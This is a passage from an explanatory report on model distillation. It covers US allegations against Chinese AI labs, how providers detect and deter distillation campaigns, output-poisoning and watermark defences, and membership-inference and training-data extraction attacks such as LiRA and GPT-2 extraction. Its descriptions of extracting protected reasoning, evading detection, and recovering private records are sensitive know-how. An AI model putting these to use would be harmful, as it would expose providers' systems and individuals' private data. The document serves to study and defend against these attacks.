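(The list also has "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI sold no models under those names, and the agencies probably mean the small versions of GPT-4.1 from April 2025.)

Later versions explain part of the problem, since DeepSeek could have used every model on the list for V3.2, which it released in December 2025. But DeepSeek last updated R1 in May 2025, before Grok 4, GPT-5, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5 came out. And no version of either model explains how DeepSeek could have distilled GPT-5 by mid-2025, since OpenAI didn't release it until August. Most likely, either the campaign continued until late 2025 and the agencies gave the wrong end date, or they merged records from several campaigns.

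The accusation may still be true, but the list is poor evidence about the original R1, the January 2025 release that made DeepSeek famous. Of the listed models with recognisable names, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time to be used for R1. OpenAI's o1, the obvious reasoning model to copy in late 2024, isn't on the list. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that the figure covers only the final training run.

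Moonshot's list has similar flaws. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 models on it, but two of the entries, "Nano Banana" and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, are the same model. The list also includes GPT-oss-20b, which nobody needs a fraudulent account to use because OpenAI published its weights.

### OpenAI's report and the October allegations

On 30 September, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes a campaign against its models. The operators had tried to get the models to reveal their protected internal reasoning, which users don't see. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption or access its stored conversations.

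The activity began at a low level on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 users to the campaign and said it had stopped it by 28 July. It attributed a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the activity came from one group. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many requests succeeded, which models they targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

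Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, eight days before the campaign peaked. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* raises the possibility that the campaign helped train K3, but most of the requests OpenAI counted came too late for that. Moonshot could have used them to train a later model.

In late October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on the outputs of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. The alleged student models were Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, launched on 17 October. The claim rests on unnamed people "with direct knowledge". NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI'sGPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* says that none of the three companies immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek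 and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support the claim, and that similar outputs alone don't prove copying.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's February disclosure gives the most detail on attribution. The company relied on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's traffic also fitted MiniMax's public product plans. These are good kinds of evidence, but Anthropic published none of the records, so outsiders have only its description.

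OpenAI published less, and when Johnson asked for more, the company declined "for security reasons" (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). The concern is real, because detailed evidence would show the operators how to avoid detection next time. But without that evidence, the companies can't expect everyone to accept their attributions.

Three agencies signed the advisory, but it adds less confirmation than that suggests, because it lists models and skills for DeepSeek and Moonshot without explaining how the agencies know. They may have their own intelligence or may have relied largely on the companies' data. The agencies write that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's September report. Anthropic says in that report that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable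 or Mythos model, and Infobae's summary links Fable with Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's defences. However, Anthropic selected the cases it described, so it may have left out a Moonshot case.

The best evidence from outside the accusing companies is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which The Straits Times published in November. It shows that Chinese universities and companies often train on the outputs of American models and sometimes say so openly. In a 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. This makes the accusations more plausible, but it is not evidence of the alleged fraudulent accounts or 151 million exchanges.

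Moonshot denied in July that it had made K3 by distillation. China's foreign ministry called similar charges by the White House "slander", according to an Ars Technica report summarised in 4o4-ai's *US accuses China of industrial-scale AI theft*. At private meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

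There is more doubt about how much the copying helped than about whether it happened. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. SCSP acknowledges that benchmarks can't settle this, because they measure how good a model is and not where its abilities came from. In SCSP's chart, the Chinese lag on a combined index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. It then grew to 9 by November 2025, although the alleged copying continued throughout those months.

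Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and presents the campaigns as a reason to keep them. It argues that Chinese progress isn't evidence that the limits have failed, because much of that progress came from American models.

### The accusers' own training data

Critics reply that the accusers built their own models from other people's work without permission. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. OpenAI faces twelve copyright cases in New York. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own and received no reply before publication.

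Anthropic has argued that training on copyrighted works is lawful "fair use" because the result is a new kind of product that doesn't replace the originals, whereas a distilled model competes directly with the service it came from. SCSP stresses that the companies restrict this use of their outputs and that the accused developers allegedly used deception to get around the restrictions. But the people who wrote the pirated books hadn't authorised their use either. The objection therefore considerably weakens the companies' moral case, but it has no bearing on whether the accounts were fraudulent.

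American developers also distil each other's models and Chinese ones. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites the South China Morning Post as reporting that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines could use it without deception.

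### Detecting a campaign from accounts and traffic

A single request made to collect training data often looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic therefore looks for repeated structure in the prompts and for signs of coordination between accounts, such as shared payment methods or synchronised timing. In Alibaba's case, the same fixed instruction appeared in requests from more than 3,500 accounts, which let Anthropic treat them as one campaign.

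The agencies recommend watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large company. The published figures show when such checks would work. Dividing requests by accounts gives these rough averages:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
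| Alibaba, busiest day | almost 3 million | over 3,500 | about 850 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Moonshot, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |
| OpenAI's case, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | over 4,000 | about 2 |

Alibaba's and Zhipu's accounts should stand out by volume alone. An account that sends six requests a day looks like an ordinary customer, so the provider has to find what connects it to thousands of others. (OpenAI counted only requests that fitted the extraction pattern, so its users may have sent other requests too.)

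Moonshot's traffic was also hard to detect because the requests came from real customers. Such requests would probably get past a statistical test of the queries, as real chat prompts did in the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues. The provider then has to rely on account and network data, which resellers also make less clear. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

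Banning accounts has only a temporary effect if the operators can replace them, and according to Just Security they did so within hours. In October, Anthropic said that it now often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start and that new safeguards had cut the data harvested by about 90% to 99%. It also reported that the reasoning tokens extracted had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100, which is the same range, so both figures may come from one measurement. Anthropic can count only the traffic it recognises, so the measured figure would also fall if distillers learned to pass as ordinary customers.

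Detection also affects honest users. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* reports that in March Anthropic introduced an undisclosed mechanism that checked for signs such as Chinese time zones, proxies and domains connected with Chinese AI companies. Anthropic withdrew it after a researcher discovered it. Many people with a Chinese time zone or a proxy have nothing to do with distillation, so such signs can justify further investigation but not a ban.

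### Shared indicators and purchased logs

A distiller blocked by one provider can turn to another. Sources cited by IBTimes UK say that Chinese laboratories shifted towards OpenAI in the autumn because Anthropic had tightened its defences. Operators also spread a campaign over several companies and cloud platforms, each of which sees only part of it.

For this reason, providers have begun to share information with one another. Anthropic shares technical indicators of the campaigns with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. OpenAI shared its July findings through government channels and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agencies also recommend that providers, cloud platforms and resellers of model access correlate their data. No company has published how many campaigns this sharing has uncovered, though Anthropic says other companies have confirmed some of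 its attributions.

None of this helps if the distiller never contacts the service. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have also bought logs of conversations that other people had with American models through legitimate accounts. The provider sees only ordinary use, because the sale happens elsewhere. A contract can forbid customers to sell their logs, but the provider can enforce it only if it finds out about the sale. The agencies' remaining recommendation is to alter the answers given to suspected distillers. Unlike a ban, this could also affect copies made from purchased logs, but only if the provider altered honest customers' answers too.

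### Legal and policy steps up to November 2026

Distillation itself isn't illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to train competing models, so a provider's clearest complaint is breach of contract. According to Caixin Global's AI-generated summary *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that American companies had chosen to lobby rather than sue because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

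The lobbying has led mostly to information sharing. In a memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science office, accused foreign actors of "industrial-scale" copying (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He promised to tell companies about copying attempts, help them coordinate and develop best practices with them (ASIS, *Distillation AI Systems*). Commentators at Lawfare welcomed the quick response but were "underwhelmed" by the measures. A presidential memorandum of 5 June then required government agencies to form partnerships with companies against malicious distillation.

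Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further on 23 July, writing that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" if distillation amounted to theft. The next day, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers to use targeted legal and commercial remedies instead of sweeping restrictions. These companies sell chips, computing services or open models, so they too have an interest in the outcome.

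In mid-September, Tom's Hardware found that efforts to sanction distillers had produced nothing official. By then, China had threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to contain China's AI industry. The Trump administration has barred civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products, but Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* attributes the ban to security concerns about the company's operations in China. On 16 November, the United States announced further limits on chip sales to China. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation the next day, the department pointed to earlier statements, including Bessent's from July.

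Chinese policy also leaves the boundary unclear. A manufacturing plan issued by eight government agencies in January 2026 supports distillation for industrial uses but does not direct companies to distil American models. According to a person familiar with the talks, Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs.

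## Making a service's outputs less useful for training a copy

Besides banning accounts, a provider can limit what anyone can learn from its outputs. It can hide the parts most useful for training a copy, or alter the outputs so that training on them works less well. OpenAI and Anthropic have concentrated on hiding. The methods that alter outputs come from research papers, and many of them use a proxy that the defender builds to stand in for the copier's model.

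### How OpenAI guards its models' reasoning

Current language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, before they answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, calls these steps protected reasoning. Customers see the final answer, a summary of the reasoning and the model's use of tools, but not the steps themselves. The steps are especially valuable for training another model because they can contain information that the answer leaves out.

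OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol three days earlier with stronger protection for this reasoning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that OpenAI trained the models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning, while still explaining their answers when someone has a legitimate reason to ask. Separate classifiers check requests for such attempts and check the models' output, including data passed to other tools, for leaked reasoning.

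The interface also ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after it. Older models, which have weaker protection, can't read the new models' reasoning. The interface restricts reuse between organisations too, according to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

OpenAI tested the protection with automated attackers that adjusted to the system's responses but couldn't see inside it. The figures are averages over six attacking models:

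| Reasoning the attacker tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These are large improvements, though OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the figures don't show how much each of the three layers contributed. A low rate matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. At 0.9%, 10,000 attempts would succeed about 90 times on average, compared with 2,290 times at the old rate. OpenAI therefore still needs to find and ban the accounts involved, and it says it has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week this year.

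### Does exact reasoning make a better student?

Hiding a teacher model's reasoning helps only if a student model learns less without it. OpenAI studied this by training two copies of the same pre-trained student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. It gave one copy the exact reasoning and the other only what a customer sees: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and interactions with tools.

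After fine-tuning, the student trained on exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. According to OKDIARIO, the student trained on exact reasoning then stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested at answering time, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the advantage more broadly, saying it persisted at "higher inference budgets". One possible explanation is that a student trained on full traces learns to reason at greater length, which doesn't help if it has to stop early.

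OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. That seems reasonable if the copier wants the best possible performance and will pay for the computing. But a serious developer would probably use reinforcement learning anyway, and after that the visible outputs were sometimes the better training data. The study measured only what the exact reasoning adds to the visible outputs, so it gives no reason to think that hiding the reasoning would stop a student model from learning a great deal from those outputs.

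### Anthropic's reductions and their cost to customers

Anthropic had introduced similar measures a few weeks earlier and credits them with the 90% to 99% fall in harvested data, though its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) calls the evidence "early". The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists three kinds of measure: controls on moving reasoning between accounts; a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts; and bans, usage caps and charges for persistent abusers.

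KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts opened since 31 August cannot change certain parts of an earlier conversation. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting reasoning.

A fall of 90% or more matters because, as an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum notes, a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain. But the remaining 1% to 10% may still be a lot. A 99% cut to the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek over two weeks in July would leave about 121,000, compared with the 10,750 examples used by the Chinese university project that trained a Qwen model on o1's answers. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that even measures which make distillation much more expensive, or the copies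 much worse, are unlikely on their own to remove the incentive to distil.

Anthropic's figure also covers only its own platform, and nobody has audited it independently. If the distillers moved to OpenAI, as anonymous sources claim, total copying may have fallen much less.

The safeguards also cause problems for honest customers. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. That could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million honest ones. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block before the model answers. This makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers, but customers blocked by mistake may have to pay too. Some companies had to adapt software they had built on Claude.

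### Changing scores to misdirect training

Withholding a model's outputs from people who might copy it usually means withholding them from customers too. By 2022, OpenAI's interface returned only 2% of its model's scores for possible next tokens, and the interface of AI21, another language-model company, returned 0.03%. In *How to Steer Your Adversary*, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) wanted to let providers return all the scores, with small changes that make them poor training data.

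Wallace's translation defence had to search 100 alternative translations of each sentence for one that would mislead a copy. Gradient redirection, a method from Mazeika's team for classifiers that return scores, calculates the best change to the scores directly.

Suppose a service returns the scores y for an input x, and the copier trains a model f on them. Each training step moves the copy's weights in the direction Gᵀy, where G lists how the logarithm of each of f's scores changes with each weight. The defender picks a direction z in which it would like to push those weights, and looks for altered scores ỹ that solve

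max (Gᵀỹ)·z subject to Σᵢ|ỹᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε

The altered scores must also be non-negative and add up to 1. The quantity to maximise equals ỹ·(Gz), so each label has a fixed value, given by its entry in Gz. The best solution moves ε/2 of probability from the least valuable labels to the most valuable one.

For example, suppose three labels have scores (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and values (−1, 0.5, 2), and the budget is ε = 0.2. The defender moves 0.1 from the first label to the third and returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which raises the push in the chosen direction from −0.4 to −0.1. The top label stays the same, so customers who need only the label are unaffected, but those who rely on the exact scores get slightly wrong information.

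Calculating G in full would take one backward pass through the network for every label. Mazeika's team calculate Gz directly, which takes about as much computation as three extra runs of the model, however many labels there are. The defender doesn't have the copier's model, so it makes these calculations on a proxy. As with transfer attacks, the change to the outputs works only to the extent that the proxy's gradients resemble those of the copy.

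Their defence, GRAD², applies to every query, because they assume that a copier's queries look normal. They compared it with earlier defences under two kinds of limit: how much accuracy the service may lose, and how far its scores may move. The table shows how often copies made under the earlier defences were wrong, for a service that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs and a copier who sends similar pictures from ImageNet:

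| Earlier defence | Service loses 1 point | Service loses 5 points | Scores move by 0.1 | Scores move by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 9.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| Adaptive misinformation (a second network supplies wrong scores) | 10.4% | 16.3% | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| MAD (turns the copy's gradient as far as possible) | 12.6% | 22.6% | 8.7% | 9.5% |

MAD was the best of the three defences when the service could give up some accuracy, but it was barely better than random changes when the scores had to stay close to the originals. Mazeika and colleagues report that GRAD² caused more errors in the copy than the best earlier defence under most limits on accuracy loss and on changes to the scores.

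### Poisoning reasoning traces

A language service usually returns text and no scores, so a defender has to change the words themselves. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this as the model generates text. It favours tokens that are already likely under the model but would make a copy trained on the text worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics.

Let ℓ be the proxy's loss on that task and θ its weights. If the proxy takes a small training step on a particular next token, ℓ changes in proportion to

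∇ℓ(θ)·∇log p(token; θ)

where p is the probability that the proxy gives to the token. A positive value means that training on this token does harm. Computing the second gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, but the same product also measures how fast log p changes when the weights move in the direction g = ∇ℓ(θ), which makes the proxy worse at the task. The defender can therefore keep two versions of the proxy, the normal one and one moved a tiny distance h in that direction, and compare the probabilities they give:

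Δ(token) = [log p(token; θ + h·g) − log p(token; θ)] / h

A token that the worse version finds more likely is a harmful one to learn from. The service then picks its next token with a probability proportional to

exp( log p_T(token)/τ + λ·Δ(token) )

where p_T is the service's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the poisoning. Suppose the service gives two possible tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and their Δ values are −2 and +2. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.05, the probabilities become 55% and 45%. Each choice changes only a little, but a reasoning trace contains many such choices.

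Savani's team tested whether the method works on a student the defender has never seen by using different model families for the proxy and the student. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, the proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was a Llama model of similar size. They compared the poisoned traces with traces generated at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. Both methods could make the student worse than it was before distillation, but the teacher's own accuracy had to fall to 20% with a higher temperature, while it could stay at 70% with antidistillation sampling.

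The poison therefore transferred from Qwen to Llama, though the test covered only one pair of small models. The method also runs the proxy twice for every token. Judging by parameter counts, this nearly doubled the computation in the test, but a small proxy would add a much smaller proportion to the computation of a very large service.

The 70% figure may also make the defence look better than customers would find it. Savani's team let the model finish its trace, then prompted it for a final answer and graded only that answer, so a model could pass with a trace that a person would find confusing. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) similarly objects that accuracy alone is not enough and that tests should also cover whether the reasoning is fluent and usable. Readability matters because the advantage of poisoning the reasoning over hiding it is that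 customers can still read it.

A service can also rewrite the trace after the model has finished it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), traces rewritten with the help of a proxy cut the student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to 10%, about the level of guessing. Replacing 30 tokens per trace had a limited effect, while the more successful method changed over 100 on average in tests on school mathematics problems.

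### How a copier can respond

A copier who suspects poisoning can try to filter out the altered traces before training. Checking the final answers wouldn't be enough, because a poisoned trace can still end in a correct answer. Strange wording is easier to notice, and it becomes more common as the defender increases λ. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats this as a game between a defender who poisons traces and a copier who tries to detect them. Its method changes only a few influential parts of each trace and keeps the rest coherent, which should make filtering harder and leave more of the reasoning intact for customers.

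Further training may be a bigger problem for the defender than filtering. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths and found that the defence breaks easily when the copier continues with reinforcement learning after distillation. Reinforcement learning rewards the student for right answers, so the student can unlearn bad habits it picked up from earlier training data. The student had only half a billion parameters and the teacher 1.5 billion, so the result may not hold for large models. But the proxy and the student were both Qwen models, which should have helped the defence. In OpenAI's study, too, reinforcement learning reduced the advantage that better training data had given one of the students.

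If this holds more widely, poisoned traces would mainly hurt copiers who can't afford further training, or who want skills where right answers are hard to reward automatically. The large developers accused of copying frontier models can afford further training.

### Altered pictures from image generators

A copier can collect prompts and pictures from a commercial image generator and train a public image model on them. In a typical generator, one network produces a compressed representation of the picture, called a latent, and a second network, the decoder, turns the latent into pixels. To train the copy, the copier uses an encoder to turn the collected pictures back into latents. The service can interfere with this by making changes to the pixels that people hardly notice but that can shift the latents a long way, so that the copy learns from the wrong latents. Attacks on services built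 on public encoders exploit the same sensitivity to small changes.

Glaze, PhotoGuard and Nightshade already alter pictures in this way, mostly to protect artists' work or personal photographs. They search for a separate change for each picture. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID*, measured how much this would add to the time an online service takes to produce one picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels:

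| Method | Search steps | Added time | Added graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 4.5 seconds | 33 GB |
| PhotoGuard | 200 | 119 seconds | 34 GB |
| Glaze | 200 | 120 seconds | 34 GB |
| Nightshade | 200 | 120 seconds | 34 GB |
| RAPID | 0 | 0 seconds | 0 GB |

RAPID adds no work per picture because the provider retrains the decoder once, in advance, so that every picture comes out already altered. Training the decoder with the older methods' objectives didn't work well. A preliminary test on pictures of faces used PixArt as the service and SSD, another public generator, as the copy. The latents moved much less than when each picture had its own search, because one set of weights had to produce a suitable change for every picture. Some of the older objectives also pull each picture towards an outside target, and others depend on random draws, which makes them harder for a single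 decoder to satisfy.

RAPID drops both from its objective and shifts each picture away from its own original latent. Wang and colleagues also found that a large shift doesn't always visibly spoil the copy's pictures, so they added a term that controls colour and makes the damage easier to see. They tested RAPID against five older methods on four generators and four data sets. They report that it did the most damage to copies in most combinations while keeping the service's own pictures close to normal.

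The defence doesn't depend on spotting the copier, who may send unlimited queries. However, the provider can't know which encoder the copier will use or how the copier will process the pictures. A fixed decoder may also leave a regular pattern across thousands of pictures, which a copier might learn to remove.

A service can instead leave pictures and text unaltered and act only on suspicious requests. According to Wang's team, Claude Fable 5 passes requests that look like distillation to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. If the detector flags an honest customer's request by mistake, that customer gets a worse answer.

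### What a watermark can prove afterwards

A provider can also mark its outputs so that a copy trained on them carries a trace of the mark. Krishna's test used planted wrong answers, which the copier might find because it holds the training data. Gradient redirection avoids this problem. The defender chooses z so that ordinary-looking scores gradually teach the copy a secret response to certain inputs. Those inputs never appear in the copy's training data, so the copier can't find the mark by searching it. Mazeika and colleagues planted such watermarks in copied classifiers, but the method needs a proxy that predicts the copy's gradients well.

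Rewritten reasoning traces can also carry a watermark, and the trace-rewriting researchers report detecting theirs with essentially no false alarms. In the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, however, one of the watermark tests gave a false alarm. Wang's team warn that ordinary image watermarks may not survive further training, and that it is uncertain whether they remain detectable after distillation.

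If the provider can query the copy, a reliable watermark can be good evidence that the copy learned from the service's outputs. The watermark can't show who collected the outputs or whether they broke the provider's terms, since the copy's developer might have bought logs or found the outputs on public web pages where customers had posted them. The provider would still need account records to prove a breach of its terms.

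## Using a public model to recover a service's training data

A service's training data may include private records, which attackers can try to uncover. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on patients' letters. An attacker who already has a letter can use membership inference to decide whether it was in the training data. If it was, the attacker would learn that the writer was a patient. In training-data extraction, the attacker recovers the text of a letter from the model without having it beforehand. In attribute inference, the attacker has part of a record and works out a missing private fact, such as the writer's age.

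A public model is most useful for membership inference, where it can serve as the reference model. Extraction often depends on membership inference, because the attacker has to pick out the real training records from a large amount of generated text.

### Comparing the target's loss with a reference model's

Here a language model's loss on a text is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability that the model gives to each one. The simplest attack treats a low loss as a sign of membership, but some texts are easy for any model:

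| | Loss on the target | Loss on the reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Text B | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The difference between the two models' losses suggests that A was in the target's training data. The reference predicts A poorly, while the target predicts it much better, giving its tokens about e^0.8, or 2.2, times the probability that the reference does on average. The target's loss alone would suggest B instead, but B is just as easy to predict for a model that never trained on it, perhaps because it is a common software licence or a list of numbers.

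If the reference model is weaker overall, almost every text will show a positive difference. An attacker with one reference therefore does better to rank many texts by their difference than to treat any positive value as proof that a text was in the training data.

### Finding memorised text in GPT-2's output

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used this comparison in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) to extract text from GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on web pages. OpenAI had published the weights but not the training data. The researchers used only the model's outputs, including its probabilities.

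They generated 200,000 texts with each of three methods: starting from nothing, starting with a high temperature to make the openings more varied, and starting from a few words of a web page. They then ranked each set in six ways and checked 100 of the top 1,000 texts in each ranking, first with web searches and then with OpenAI's help against the training data. Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 were distinct memorised texts. The table shows how many of each 100 were memorised under four of the rankings:

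| Ranking | Starting from nothing | High temperature at first | Starting from web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's loss alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with GPT-2 Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with GPT-2 Small | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |

GPT-2 Small and Medium are public models with about a twelfth and a quarter as many parameters as the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI trained all three on the same data, but smaller models memorise less of it. In one test, the full model reproduced every web link that occurred at least 33 times in a single training document, while GPT-2 Small, given the same prompt, reproduced none.

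The best reference by this count was zlib, a file compression program that shrinks repetitive text to very little. A text that GPT-2 predicts well but zlib compresses poorly may therefore be memorised training data. However, comparison with zlib mostly found widely published text, such as news headlines and licences. It found only one random-looking string, such as an identification code, while comparison with the small and medium models found 13 and 10 respectively. For an attacker who wants private data, those rare strings may be more useful than a high hit rate.

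The 604 texts included contact details for 16 private individuals. The team also extracted an 87-character random string that appeared ten times in one training document and nowhere else in the training data. However, the attacker can't choose what to extract this way.

### A likelihood-ratio test with many reference models

With a single reference model, an attacker can't tell how large a difference is normal for a particular text. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, solve this by training many reference models, some with the record in their training data and some without. They fit one normal distribution to the losses of the models that trained on the record and another to the losses of those that didn't. If the target's loss on the record is ℓ, the test, which they call LiRA, computes

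Λ = p_in(ℓ) / p_out(ℓ)

where p_in and p_out are the heights of the two curves at ℓ. A high ratio suggests that the target trained on the record.

Suppose models trained on text A have an average loss of 1.3 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and models not trained on it have an average loss of 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The target's loss of 1.2 then gives Λ = 1.76/0.135, or about 13. If the second group's standard deviation were 0.8, Λ would be only about 6, because a loss of 1.2 would be less unusual for a model that had not been trained on A.

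An "offline" version of the test needs less computation. It uses only models trained without the record and calculates how often such a model would have a loss on the record as low as the target's. For text A, this is 2.3% if the standard deviation of these models' losses is 0.4, and 16% if it is 0.8. The attacker can train these models once and reuse them for later records, whereas the full test needs models trained on each new record.

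Carlini and Chien's team also argue that average accuracy is the wrong way to judge such attacks. They compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else with one that is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only the first is a serious threat. They recommend reporting the share of members that an attack identifies (the true-positive rate) when the share of non-members it wrongly calls members (the false-positive rate) is very low. If 100 of 10,000 people are in a data set, an attack with a 5% false-positive rate wrongly calls 495 people members, while one with a 0.1% rate does so for about ten.

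An attack using only the target's loss correctly guessed 60% of the time whether an image was among the 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs used to train a classifier. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members of the training set, and only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members. LiRA identified about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard it as the best attack of its kind at extremely low false-positive rates.

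### How pre-trained weights reduce the cost

Training dozens of large language models from scratch is too expensive for most attackers. But if a company fine-tuned a public model on private data, the attacker can start from the same weights and repeat only the fine-tuning. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) describes reference models made this way with LoRA, which Jahan and Sun used to copy a medical model for about $12. The researchers kept the candidate records out of the reference models' training data, as the offline test requires.

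The attacker can skip training and use the base model as the reference, since it was released before the company fine-tuned it and normally wasn't trained on the private data. EZ-MIA, an attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), runs a text once through the service and once through the base model. It focuses on the tokens that the service predicts incorrectly, because both models usually give correctly predicted tokens a high probability, which is weak evidence of membership.

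An unmodified base model can be a misleading reference, however. Suppose text A is a medical letter, with a loss of 2.0 on the base model and 1.2 on the hospital's model. If a model fine-tuned on other hospitals' letters has a loss of 1.3 on A, most of the drop comes from learning how medical letters read, and only the remaining 0.1 is evidence that A was in the training data. An attacker with similar letters can fine-tune a better reference. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) describes SPV-MIA, a method that an attacker without such letters can use, which trains the reference on text generated by the target.

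Public weights help much less when the attacker wants to learn about the pre-training data. The test requires models that were certainly not trained on the record, but public language models often share training data. For example, Dolma and RedPajama, two large public text collections, each contain a complete copy of a third, C4.

### Limited success on pre-training data

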